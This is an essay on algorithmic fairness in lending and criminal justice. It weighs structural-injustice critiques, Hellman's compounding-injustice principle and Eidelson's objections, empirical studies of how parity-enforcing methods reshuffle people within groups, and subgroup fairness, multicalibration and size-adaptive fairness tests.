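A lender could meet both objections by paying compensation and studying causes, yet still examine only one decision. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) uses Young's work to argue that this focus is too narrow. For Young, structural injustice usually results from many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, so there may be no single wrongdoer.

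Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. She applies for a loan from a bank whose lending algorithm comes from the same company and satisfies an equal opportunity criterion. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But rents stay high, and she probably sinks into debt. The loan was fair by the chosen measure, but the company and the landlords continue the practices that made her need it.

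The story shows that a fair decision can leave the source of a problem untouched. It is less convincing as a reason to call the fairness of the loan "largely beside the point", as Kasirzadeh does. If the bank had refused Mandy and lent to a man with the same finances, she would have had a further complaint. Equal opportunity also protects only applicants who would repay, so it doesn't require the bank to lend to Mandy if she can't. Kasirzadeh's considered position is milder, since it treats distributive and structural justice as complements.

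In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) extends the same objection to all of "formal algorithmic fairness", Green's term for the method of testing decisions one at a time. If judges used a perfect version of COMPAS to jail exactly the defendants who would reoffend, they would make no errors and so satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, but they would jail a larger share of black defendants than of white ones. Green would still consider this unjust, because segregation, poor schools and other discrimination helped raise the risk among black defendants, and jail would add to the damage.

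The legal scholar Sandra Mayson reaches a similar conclusion in *Bias In, Bias Out*. Critics of risk scores usually propose removing inputs that correlate with race, equalising the predictions, or returning to human judgement. Mayson calls these strategies superficial at best. Any prediction uses the past to guess the future, including a human judge's prediction of reoffending in a racially stratified society.

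### Green's way out of the impossibility results

Green thinks that looking beyond the decision also changes how we should read the proofs that fairness criteria conflict. Suppose that in both groups the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves do repay. It then approves 60 people in A, of whom 48 repay, and 30 in B, of whom 24 repay. Those approvals include 12 of the 40 people in A who would default, or 30%, but only six of the 70 in B, or about 9%. With both 80% figures held equal across the groups, Chouldechova's identity implies that the approval rates among people who would default will differ as long as the base rates do.

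Green's argument then proceeds as follows:

1. The proofs concern predictions about an existing population, so they take the base rates as given. People who treat the conflict as a limit on fairness in general also take for granted what happens to someone with a bad prediction.
2. Both are partly the work of institutions, and institutions can change.
3. One kind of reform reduces the hierarchy that made the base rates unequal. Green calls this the relational response. If 60 people in B would repay, the lender could keep the same 80% figures and would approve 30% of would-be defaulters in both groups. The conflict would disappear.
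4. Another kind of reform makes less depend on the decision, which Green calls the structural response. A state could abolish most pretrial detention, or offer high-risk defendants help instead of a cell. Errors might remain unequal, but they would do less harm.
5. Only after choosing reforms should anyone ask whether an algorithm could help. Several American states use algorithms to speed up the clearing of criminal records, for example. Sometimes the answer will be that no algorithm is needed.

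For the structural response, Green draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls high-stakes competitions for scarce opportunities "bottlenecks". People argue bitterly over admission to elite American universities partly because there are few other routes to a comfortable life. Creating more routes would make every admissions rule matter less. In lending, the equivalent might be public help with housing, so that people whom banks refuse have somewhere decent to live.

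Green's two responses escape the conflict in different senses. The theorems allow an exception when base rates are equal. Lowering the stakes leaves the math unchanged, and Green accepts this in saying that the conflict might then merely be less concerning. Fazelpour and Lipton offer a compatible reading, in which the proofs show that one agent can't end every disparity at once because a decision-maker controls only its own predictions. None of this helps a judge who must choose between criteria now, while base rates still differ. Green concedes that changing social norms may take time and that more individual remedies may be necessary in the meantime.

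### Compounding an injustice

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) offers that judge or lender something closer to a rule. Hellman asks how we should treat victims of injustice when we deal with them now, leaving aside the duties to compensate them and to build a better society. The answer is that if an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it, even for someone who had no part in the original wrong. A person or institution compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting, and so making the harm worse or more entrenched.

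In one example, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, and abused women are more likely to die in the coming year. The insurer's figures are correct, but by charging her more, it makes the abuse that has already hurt her cost her money as well.

In another of Hellman's examples, racial discrimination by employers has kept Darnell's salary low. A lender, aware that relying on income shuts out many black applicants, uses machine learning to find other predictors and chooses credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may well have damaged all of these too. Hellman doesn't rule out that better tools will find predictors less affected by injustice, but thinks someone would have to design them to look for such predictors. More accurate data wouldn't help, since Darnell's record is already accurate.

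Other reasons can outweigh the principle. For example, Hellman doesn't think that someone must stay with an abusive partner because the partner was once a victim of abuse. An insurer that ignores whether applicants have been abused may lose customers to rivals that don't, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary, and many American states have one. In lending and hiring, Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who narrowly miss the standard.

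Even so, Hellman's principle selects different people from those parity might help. Suppose the lender requires a score of 600 and three applicants have 590. Dina belongs to B, and employers excluded her parents. Felix also belongs to B, but his parents are rich and he has simply been careless. Greta belongs to A, and a fraudster took her family's savings. If those wrongs explain Dina's and Greta's low scores, the principle favours them. Statistical parity gives the lender a reason to approve a member of B, whether Dina or Felix.

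### Eidelson's objections

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees with Hellman that accurate decisions can be objectionable, but doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. He thinks other considerations explain why we sympathise with people like Amy.

She is already badly off through no fault of her own, and that alone is a reason not to burden her further. The reason would be just as strong if an illness had shortened her life expectancy. Hellman is more confident that we should avoid compounding injustice, and leaves open whether we should avoid compounding misfortune too.

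The insurer also profits from the abuse, which can look like acceptance of it. Eidelson argues that this impression explains much of why such cases seem wrong, because it persists even when there is no earlier injustice to compound. For example, an employer might reject a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about black candidates. American racism has done her little harm so far, but the rejection seems wrong in the same way.

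Eidelson then considers a case that doesn't give that impression. A state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners are safe to release early. One prisoner fails, but would have passed if nobody had abused him as a child. The state has no interest in the abuse, and the trait it tests for would matter just as much if nobody were ever abused. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

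An income requirement for a loan looks much like the personality test. Two applicants might be equally poor and equally likely to default, but one is poor because employers excluded her parents and the other because a flood destroyed his family's shop. Hellman has grounds to say that the lender should be more reluctant to refuse the first. Eidelson would deny this, unless approving her would do more good. In a published reply, Hellman suggests that their intuitions on this question may simply differ, and it is hard to see what argument would settle it.

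Eidelson's own objection to accurate selection is that it sustains patterned inequality, inequality that follows visible and socially important traits such as race. Such patterns do special harm. When employers use a trait as a shortcut for judging skill, people with that trait have less reason to acquire skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Disadvantage also concentrates in segregated neighbourhoods and networks, where one person's bad luck reduces other people's chances, and stigma makes the rest of society less willing to help.

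Eidelson says the case for breaking up the pattern would be no weaker if the same pattern had somehow arisen innocently. He therefore disagrees with anyone who bases the complaint on a debt to the excluded families. He can also object to rules that compound no injustice, such as a needless height requirement that keeps women out of a job. But his objection depends on a rule's results. If a bank relaxed its mortgage criteria and many of the new black borrowers lost their homes, racial inequality might get worse, and Eidelson would then prefer the stricter criteria despite the larger gap in approvals.

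### Would it still be evidence?

A more recent proposal, in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), is similar to Eidelson's point about traits that would matter anyway. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti compare two policing algorithms. One uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

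Both systems send police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is more common, so innocent residents there run a greater risk of a wrongful stop or a shooting. Yet the forecasting system seems less fair, and Loi and colleagues argue that existing theories don't explain why. The police could equalise the two systems' false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, and the forecasting system would still seem less fair. Hellman's principle counts against both systems, since both add to the burdens on neighbourhoods that injustice has made dangerous.

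Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be evidence in a similar world without the injustice. To apply the test, we identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and check whether that mechanism is part of the injustice. If it is, we imagine the unjust part gone and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.

Camera footage passes the test because cameras would show who was at the scene in the same way in a just society. Many crime records fail because they predict future crime in a neighbourhood largely as a result of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to minority areas, which led to segregation, poor schools and unemployment. But records of thefts at a busy railway station pass, since crowds attract pickpockets in any society.

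When evidence fails, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using it to punish or restrict people, but they think failure can even strengthen the case for using it to help. Suppose low income predicts that a medical treatment will go badly because poor patients can't get to their appointments. A hospital shouldn't withhold the treatment for that reason, but it could use the prediction to decide who needs transport. Suppose instead that a drug works less well in people with diabetes, which better transport wouldn't change. That evidence passes, even if injustice explains why some of them have diabetes.

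One objection is that nobody knows what a just world would look like. Loi and colleagues answer that reasonable confidence is enough. Without segregation, eyewitnesses would still recognise suspects, but postcodes would probably no longer predict who repays a loan. The test also depends on sharing their intuition about the cameras, and a resident whom the police wrongly stop may not care which system sent the officers.

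Postcodes fail the test, so the lender should be wary of using them to refuse loans, though it might use them to decide where to offer longer loans at lower interest. Income seems to pass, because people with less money find it harder to repay in any society. The low incomes in B, like the diabetes, result from injustice, but they still make repayment harder. A lender could discard every input that fails the test and still approve half as many people in B as in A.

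### What the lender should do tomorrow

Defenders of parity can accept much of this criticism, because a limited tool can still be useful. Fazelpour and Lipton themselves call many of the metrics "useful diagnostics". Green recommends formal methods when a gap doesn't reflect social hierarchy and the decision doesn't deepen such a hierarchy. The argument about repair counts only against someone who thinks equal approval rates are all that employers owe, and few defenders of parity have said that.

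Defenders can also ask the critics for an alternative. The lender has 200 applications to decide, and it can't reform the labour market first. If it drops parity without replacing it, it will probably approve whoever seems most likely to repay, and B will get half as many loans as A. Fazelpour and Lipton say that decision-makers need a coherent account of when to intervene, but don't supply one. Kasirzadeh follows Young in assigning more responsibility to those with more power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise. A large bank may learn from this that it should do something about housing, but not which applicants to approve.

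Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, answer more directly that each use of an algorithm should be judged by whether it worsens or reduces existing racial stratification. They discuss car insurers that track where people drive. Someone who commutes through dangerous neighbourhoods to a badly paid job may pay more, and in the United States that burden falls disproportionately on black drivers. Equal error rates wouldn't settle whether an insurer should use such data. Their standard addresses that question, but it is hard to apply. The lender can easily count approvals, but to judge their impact it would need evidence about what happens after the decision, including whether 15 more loans in B would lead to 15 more secure homes or 15 more defaults.

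Hellman's principle and the test of Loi and colleagues require less foresight. Under them, the lender could immediately stop refusing people because of their postcode and give the benefit of the doubt to applicants like Dina whose scores fall just short because of an identifiable wrong. These steps would probably leave most of the gap between 60 and 30 in place, since most of the people in B who would default don't have scores just below the cutoff.

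## What enforcing parity does to people inside each group

A lender that adopts equal approval rates has to change some of its decisions, and the criterion doesn't specify which applicants' decisions to change. Since 2018, several research teams have measured how methods for enforcing parity criteria affect members of the same group. A method may make results within the group more unequal, or it may leave the overall spread about the same while some members gain approval and others lose it.

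### More inequality, mostly by a little

Proposition 3.3 shows that minimising the gap between groups can raise total inequality, but it does not give the size of the increase. In 2018 Speicher and colleagues looked for the effect in two datasets that fairness researchers often use. These were the COMPAS data, which covers 5,786 defendants, and the Adult data, a set of American census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year.

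The earlier comparison for one COMPAS model, with inequality of about 0.01 between groups and almost 0.6 in total, is misleading because the total comes from a system nobody would use. Total inequality rises as the model labels more defendants high risk. If it labels all of them high risk, the 55% who would not reoffend get a benefit of 0 and the other 45% get 1, so total inequality is 0.61. When the model was tuned for accuracy, the total was only 0.145, and inequality between groups made up at most about 7% of it.

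Speicher and colleagues then trained models on COMPAS with increasingly tight limits on the difference between how often white and other defendants were wrongly labelled high risk. As the limit tightened, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total inequality rose only while the limit fell from roughly 80% to 60% of its starting value. Enforcing parity can therefore increase inequality, but this result comes from one method on one dataset.

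Dentcheva and Tian made a broader comparison in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (August 2026). They calculated the same within-group index for an unconstrained classifier and for several that had to meet a parity constraint. They ran each test 100 times, on the Adult data and on a newer American dataset about public health insurance. For the insurance data, they trained the classifiers on Californians and tested them on people from eight states.

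Every constraint-based method raised inequality within groups in every setting, but usually only slightly. On the insurance data, with groups defined by sex, within-group inequality was 0.1453 for the unconstrained classifier and 0.1456 for the worst constrained one. This is a weak test because coverage rates were nearly equal across groups from the start, so the constraints hardly changed the classifiers. The gaps between women and men are much larger in the Adult data, where the published figures imply that one method enforcing equalised odds raised within-group inequality by about 8%.

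Dentcheva and Tian's method lowered inequality within groups by about 3% on Adult with groups defined by sex, between 5% and 6% with groups defined by race, and 10% to 11% on the insurance data. Their method doesn't require equal rates. During training, it penalises a classifier whose errors are worse for some groups than for others. It also brought the true positive rates of women and men on Adult closer together, raising the ratio of the lower to the higher from 0.83 to 0.95. A gap between groups can therefore be narrowed without increasing inequality within them. This is consistent with Proposition 3.3, since an ordinary classifier is rarely the best possible rule. In Florida, Georgia and Texas, however, the method classified people less well than its rivals.

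Two features of the index limit what these results can establish. The index tends to fall when a system approves more people, as in the example of the lender that approves everyone, so a lower figure doesn't always mean more even treatment. It also doesn't account for who receives which benefit, so it could barely change even if very different people get loans.

### Equally fair models, different people

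Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, looked at who the methods affect. For each of five datasets, they trained a neural network purely for accuracy and then applied five methods of moving it towards statistical parity:

- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess each person's group.
- Reject option classification changes the predictions about which the original model was least confident.
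- Learning fair representations re-encodes the data so that they reveal less about group membership.
- Threshold optimisation keeps the original scores but gives each group its own cut-off.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction builds a parity constraint into the training.

On every dataset tested, less than 9% of the people whose predictions were changed by at least one method had them changed by every method. For parity methods on a credit card default dataset, the share was below 2%.

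These figures are less dramatic than they sound. A person counts towards the overlap only if every method changes their prediction, and some methods change far more predictions than others. On the credit data, reject option classification changed 0.42% of predictions and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.41%. Even if the second method changed every prediction that the first did, the overlap would be at most about 2%. Krco and colleagues also matched the models' accuracy only loosely, with a range of 77% to 83% on Adult, so part of the disagreement is between more and less accurate models.

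Their other test avoids both problems by comparing each method with itself. They ran every method ten times on the same data. In each cell below, the first figure is the average percentage of people whose prediction changed, and the second is the percentage whose prediction changed in all ten runs.

| Data | Adversarial debiasing | Reject option | Fair representations | Threshold optimisation | Exponentiated gradient |
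|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 11.55 / 4.15 | 11.17 / 11.17 | 11.66 / 2.40 | 8.57 / 8.49 | 18.89 / 0.06 |
| Bank (savings deposits) | 8.20 / 1.18 | 1.65 / 1.65 | 8.77 / 7.28 | 3.79 / 2.72 | 9.37 / 0.16 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 16.54 / 1.51 | 13.64 / 13.64 | 24.51 / 3.25 | 15.98 / 13.52 | 31.12 / 29.70 |
| Credit (default) | 7.43 / 3.10 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 6.74 / 4.21 | 1.03 / 0.64 | 18.41 / 0.03 |
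| Dutch (occupation) | 20.71 / 12.96 | 47.66 / 47.66 | 25.75 / 4.57 | 18.20 / 17.32 | 27.35 / 0.01 |

Reject option classification always changes the same people because it involves no randomness, and threshold optimisation comes close. With the other three methods, whether someone's prediction changes often depends on the run. On Adult, learning fair representations changed nearly 12% of predictions each time, but only 2.4% of people were affected every time. (The 29.70 for exponentiated gradient on COMPAS may be an error. It is far out of line with that method's other results, including 0.07 on the same data under equalised odds.)

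The table doesn't show how much of this arbitrariness comes from enforcing parity. An ordinary neural network also gives some people different answers each time it's retrained, and Krco and colleagues don't separate that variation in their figures from whatever the parity methods add. They do cite a theoretical result by Carol Long and colleagues that fairness constraints make such disagreement worse.

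Methods with similar overall scores can also reach parity in opposite ways. Three methods had 82% or 83% accuracy on the Adult dataset and similar parity scores. The table shows the share of men and the share of women that each method predicted to be high earners, the favourable outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
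| Reject option | 9.3% | 8.8% |

Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, reject option classification takes the favourable prediction from about 186 men and gives it to no additional women, a pure case of levelling down. Learning fair representations takes it from about 105 men, on balance, and gives it to about 91 women. Comparing only accuracy and parity would give an engineer little reason to prefer one method to the other.

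With exponentiated gradient reduction on Adult, 37% of the changes worked against parity because they were favourable to men or unfavourable to women. Krco and colleagues think some of these may be side effects of keeping the model accurate. Women's and men's overall rates were close, but among people under about 26, one rate was still less than half the other under nearly every method. Young women therefore gained much less from the correction than women in general.

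### New rankings inside each group

A model usually gives each person a score before anyone sets a cut-off, and the scores rank the members of each group. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) compared these rankings before and after applying seven methods to five datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of people, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

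Methods that act only after training, such as threshold optimisation, left the scores unchanged. The others changed them, sometimes drastically. On Adult, learning fair representations produced a ranking of women whose tau with the original was 0.002, so the two were practically unrelated. The original model ranked a randomly chosen high-earning woman above a randomly chosen low-earning one 81% of the time. The new model did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. On data about law students, another method largely reversed the ranking, with a tau of −0.758.

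But a different ranking can also be a better one. Adversarial debiasing also changed the order of women on Adult, with a tau of 0.78, and raised that 81% to 83%. The same figure for men rose from 83% to 84%. Some people who moved down had probably been ranked too high before, at least if the income records are a fair standard.

The methods also approved very different shares of people. About 24% of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. The original model predicted that 24.7% do, reject option classification predicted 39.3%, and learning fair representations predicted only 0.5%. Learning fair representations had an almost perfect parity score because it approved almost no one.

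Goethals and colleagues ran every method on its default settings, which explains some of these extremes. When Krco and colleagues tuned learning fair representations for the same data, it approved about 17%. Reject option classification approved about 9% in their test, compared with 39.3% in the test by Goethals and colleagues. Whether this method helps women or only harms men seems to depend heavily on how an engineer sets it up, and the parity criterion doesn't specify which setup to use.

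### When a group needs a new order

Goethals and colleagues don't consider every reranking a fault. They proved a theorem about when it makes sense. Each person has a fair probability, p, of deserving approval, and a model trained on biased data gives them a score, S. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- Within each group, the scores keep people in the fair order. For almost any two members x and x′, if p(x) ≤ p(x′), then S(x) ≤ S(x′).
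- For every optimal decision rule based on p, a lender can make the same decisions by giving each group its own cut-off on S. A rule is optimal here if no other rule approves more of the deserving without also approving more of the undeserving.

Suppose bias lowers every score in group B by 10%. Someone in B with a fair probability of 0.5 then scores 0.45. The lender can correct this by lowering B's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45, without changing how people in B rank against each other.

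Now suppose the bias affects only some members of B. Employers excluded Dina's parents, and her score is 0.4 although her fair probability is 0.6. Felix has only been careless, and his score and fair probability are both 0.5. A lender that wanted to approve everyone with a fair probability above 0.55 would approve Dina and not Felix. No cut-off on the scores can do that, because any cut-off low enough to approve Dina also approves Felix. By the same reasoning, if the scores reverse the fair order of two members, no cut-off on the scores matches a cut-off on fair probabilities that falls between them.

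Goethals and colleagues conclude that, at least for statistical parity and equal opportunity, an engineer who believes there is no bias within groups has no practical reason to use anything but separate cut-offs. Yet many popular methods rerank people without assuming any such bias. Separate cut-offs may be unlawful, however, because they require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat otherwise identical people differently because of it. A lender who cannot legally use them may have to accept some reranking.

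The theorem also assumes that S is the most accurate score the biased data allow. Real scores contain ordinary errors too, and fixing those is another good reason to change a ranking. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe p. If employers' past discrimination really has made Dina more likely to default, whether her fair probability is 0.6 or 0.4 depends on which disadvantages one thinks should count against her. Even where there is bias within a group, the theorem shows only that some reranking is necessary, not that a particular method will move Dina up instead of someone else.

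### Turning away the best applicants

A lender that may use separate cut-offs for each group can therefore satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity without reshuffling people within a group. Predictive parity, however, can reward a lender for approving people who are less likely to repay. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) worked out how a profit-maximising lender would satisfy predictive parity. They call a rule fair within a group if nobody it rejects is more likely to repay than somebody it approves in that group.

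In one simulation, a bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. Without a fairness requirement, it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 30%. One group is ten times as large as the other and has a lower base rate of repayment. If the same share of approved borrowers must repay in both groups, the bank profits most by aiming for 56%. The smaller group's base rate is higher than that, so the bank has to lower the repayment rate among the borrowers it approves from that group, which it does by rejecting the applicants most likely to repay.

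Suppose, for example, that five applicants from the smaller group have repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 44%. Their average is 62.8%, which is too high to match the larger group's 56%. Rejecting the person with 44% would raise it to 67.5%. Rejecting the person with 90% lowers it to 56%, and the bank still makes four loans. These loans are worth an average of 0.56 × 7 − 0.44 × 3 = 2.6 each, so the bank wants to make as many as it can. It could instead raise standards in the larger group until more than 56% of borrowers there repaid, but it would give up far more profitable loans that way.

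Baumann and colleagues proved that if the required share is below a group's base rate, the most profitable rule for that group approves everyone up to some limit and nobody above it. They also considered a stricter criterion, which also requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid be the same in every group. The best rule under this criterion is unfair within every group but one.

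They derived what a lender has an incentive to do, but a real bank might be too embarrassed to do it. The result also depends on requiring exact equality. If the rule instead required at least 56% of borrowers in each group to repay, the bank could approve all five applicants. This is another argument for the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. Baumann's later thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), questions whether fairness constraints are appropriate when they make some subgroups significantly worse off.

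### What benchmark data leave out

Four of the teams used the Adult dataset, and three of those four also used COMPAS. A quirk of either dataset could therefore appear in several papers and look like independent confirmation.

These tests also give no one a real loan or job. When a woman's prediction in the Adult data changes from low to high income, the records do not show whether a favourable decision would have helped her or harmed her, as a loan does when the borrower defaults.

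Organisations also rarely use a model's predictions directly. Goethals and colleagues point out that an employer usually has a fixed number of jobs and will move the cut-off until it has the right number of candidates. It would quickly abandon a method that approved only 0.5% of applicants. With a fixed number of places, the pure levelling down in the Adult data would also become a transfer. Changing the cut-off would not undo reranking, so reranking is the more worrying of the two effects for a deployed system.

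Finally, the tests rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. If arrests misrepresent who reoffends, a ranking that looks less accurate on COMPAS might be the fairer one. Goethals and colleagues admit that this is awkward for the field, because researchers measure accuracy with the same outcomes they distrust when they argue for a correction.

### Wrong or correction?

If the original ranking put Felix above Dina only because employers had excluded her parents, moving her up corrects an error. Felix loses a place that he held because of an injustice to someone else, so he has little reason to complain. But none of the parity methods in these experiments is designed to identify people like Dina. They use only her group and her recorded features, and would help her more than Felix only if those features happened to reflect the exclusion.

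Reshuffling most clearly wrongs a person who loses a loan to a member of the same group who is less likely to repay, when no past injustice explains the switch. The bank that rejects its best applicants does this deliberately, but a method that changes the decisions for randomly chosen people, like one in Goethals and colleagues' study, may do it by accident.

The hardest cases involve people who are about equally qualified. Krco and colleagues found that most methods mainly change the original model's low-confidence predictions, so many of the people whose decisions change are probably close calls. They argue that choosing between such people is still unfair when nobody can justify the choice. A defender of parity could reply that the original model's choice was no better justified. That seems right about any single decision, but it doesn't excuse the lender for hiding the arbitrariness.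 The lender could hold an open lottery among the close calls, or choose a method that gives the same answer every time.

A lender could help researchers find out how common each kind of case is. The researchers would take one pool of applicants, fix the number of loans, and compare the original model with the same scores under separate cut-offs for each group, and with a model trained under a parity constraint. Training the constrained and unconstrained models many times would show how much arbitrariness parity adds. The lender would also have to approve some applicants at random across the whole range of scores, and bear the losses, because it normally never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid. To tell Dina's case from Felix's, the researchers would need evidence from outside the credit file, such as records showing which employers refused to hire which applicants' parents.

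## Whether finer groups solve the problem

Equal approval rates for women and men can hide unequal treatment among women. A natural response is to compare smaller groups, such as black women over 50. The concern with such combined categories is called intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. But most fairness measures handle only one sensitive attribute, usually with two values, as Bian and You (2025) point out in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

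### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which broad comparisons fail. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of four groups, black men, black women, white men and white women, and approves all the black men and white women but nobody else.

| Approved | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
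| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can satisfy statistical parity between men and women and between black and white applicants while rejecting every black woman and every white man. If half the applicants in each of the four groups would repay, the lender can also satisfy equalised odds for sex and for race. Real lending decisions are unlikely to follow such an exact pattern, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations of subgroup fairness when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

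Their remedy is subgroup fairness, which requires parity for many overlapping groups at once. It can't cover every conceivable group. Anyone could define a group as "the people this lender misjudged", and every imperfect lender would then fail, much as every imperfect court did in Cangiotti and Loi's argument. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from people's protected attributes. They also weight each gap by the size of the group:

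share of the population in the group × gap between the group's approval rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

In the example, black women are a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the left-hand side is 0.125. A lender required to keep it below 0.01 would far exceed that limit.

### Searching a million groups

Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, so checking every group separately is hard. Kearns and colleagues show that an auditor can instead try to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example, the rule "black man or white woman" predicts every decision. More generally, if a lender approves half of its applicants and some rule predicts its decisions better than chance, either the people the rule picks out or everyone else will have an unusual approval rate.

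Finding such a rule can be very hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit every possible population in a reasonable time, even if the groups are only combinations of yes-or-no attributes. This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary machine learning methods often find good predictive rules in real data, and an auditor can use them too. But a badly treated group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

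To enforce subgroup fairness, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs. The Learner proposes a decision rule that makes few mistakes. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap and, if the gap exceeds γ, adds a penalty for it. The Learner then proposes a new rule that accounts for all the penalties so far. After thousands of rounds, the final system picks at random among the rules the Learner has proposed.

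They tested this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor looked for groups of communities that the system wrongly labelled high-crime unusually often or rarely, using 18 attributes mostly related to race. Labelling every community low-crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The system's error rate was about 12% when a weighted gap of 0.025 was allowed, and about 21% when the Auditor could find no gap at all. Achieving subgroup fairness therefore meant losing about half of the system's improvement over labelling every community low-crime. The test measured results on the same data that trained the system, so it doesn't show how well the guarantee would hold for new cases.

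Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply the same idea to scores. Ordinary calibration lets a lender give everyone in group B a 30% chance of repaying if 30% of them repay. Multicalibration requires scores to match actual frequencies in every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can identify from the data. These groups needn't be defined by race or sex. If people in B who always paid their rent on time repay 80% of their loans, a lender with rent records could no longer score them at 30%. Unlike most parity criteria, multicalibration needn't reduce overall accuracy, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method can correct any predictor without making it less accurate. In the worst case, achieving it is about as hard computationally as auditing subgroup fairness. Like ordinary calibration, it doesn't address the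 causes of unequal repayment rates.

### Splitting groups relabels inequality

Under the inequality index from economics, dividing groups by a second attribute can only raise the between-group part of total inequality or leave it unchanged (Speicher and colleagues, Proposition 3.4). Splitting a group replaces its one average with several, and these can't be less spread out than the single average was. If we keep splitting until each person is a group, the between-group part equals total inequality, leaving none within groups.

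If approval counts as a benefit of 1 and rejection as 0 in the two-by-two example, total inequality is 0.5. The between-group part is zero when people are grouped by sex or race alone, but it is the full 0.5 for the four groups that combine the two.

The original lending example is less extreme. When the lender approves exactly the applicants who would repay, the gap between A and B accounts for 9% of total inequality. Suppose that 30 of B's 100 applicants come from families whom employers excluded, and that none of these 30 gets a loan, while 30 of the other 70 do. Treating the excluded families as a separate group raises the between-group share to 17%. This is useful because it reveals a pattern that comparing A and B concealed, but it doesn't change anyone's loan decision.

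A rise in the between-group share of inequality is also not, by itself, evidence of discrimination. When Speicher and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants by combinations of sex, race and age, this share grew with the number of groups. Some growth would occur even if the groups were meaningless. If someone sorted the 200 loan applicants into 100 random pairs, differences between pairs would on average account for about half of total inequality.

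### When a group is too small to judge

The same problem affects approval rates. If a lender approves half of all applicants, a group of four will quite often have no approvals by chance alone. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), replaces fixed limits, such as a ten-point gap, with statistical tests that adapt to the group's size. The tests first appeared in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).

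The method counts approvals and refusals in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it simulates many pairs of approval rates that could plausibly have produced the counts, and finds the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates. It reports a violation only if that range excludes zero.

Ferrara also calculates how badly a lender would have to treat a small group before the test could detect it.

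| Share of all applicants refused | Size of the group | Refusals needed to show a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, it could refuse every member of a group of 34 without failing the test. The group may have been unlucky or completely excluded, and we can't tell which from the approval figures. In Ferrara's experiments on COMPAS, a fixed ten-point limit flagged one small group in about half of 20 random samples, while under the new test there was consistently too little evidence. In the Adult data, the fixed limit missed a statistically clear gap of less than ten points in a large group.

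An auditor who tests 2,592 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, should also expect about 130 false alarms even if the lender treats everyone alike. Auditors can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence, but then they will miss more real gaps.

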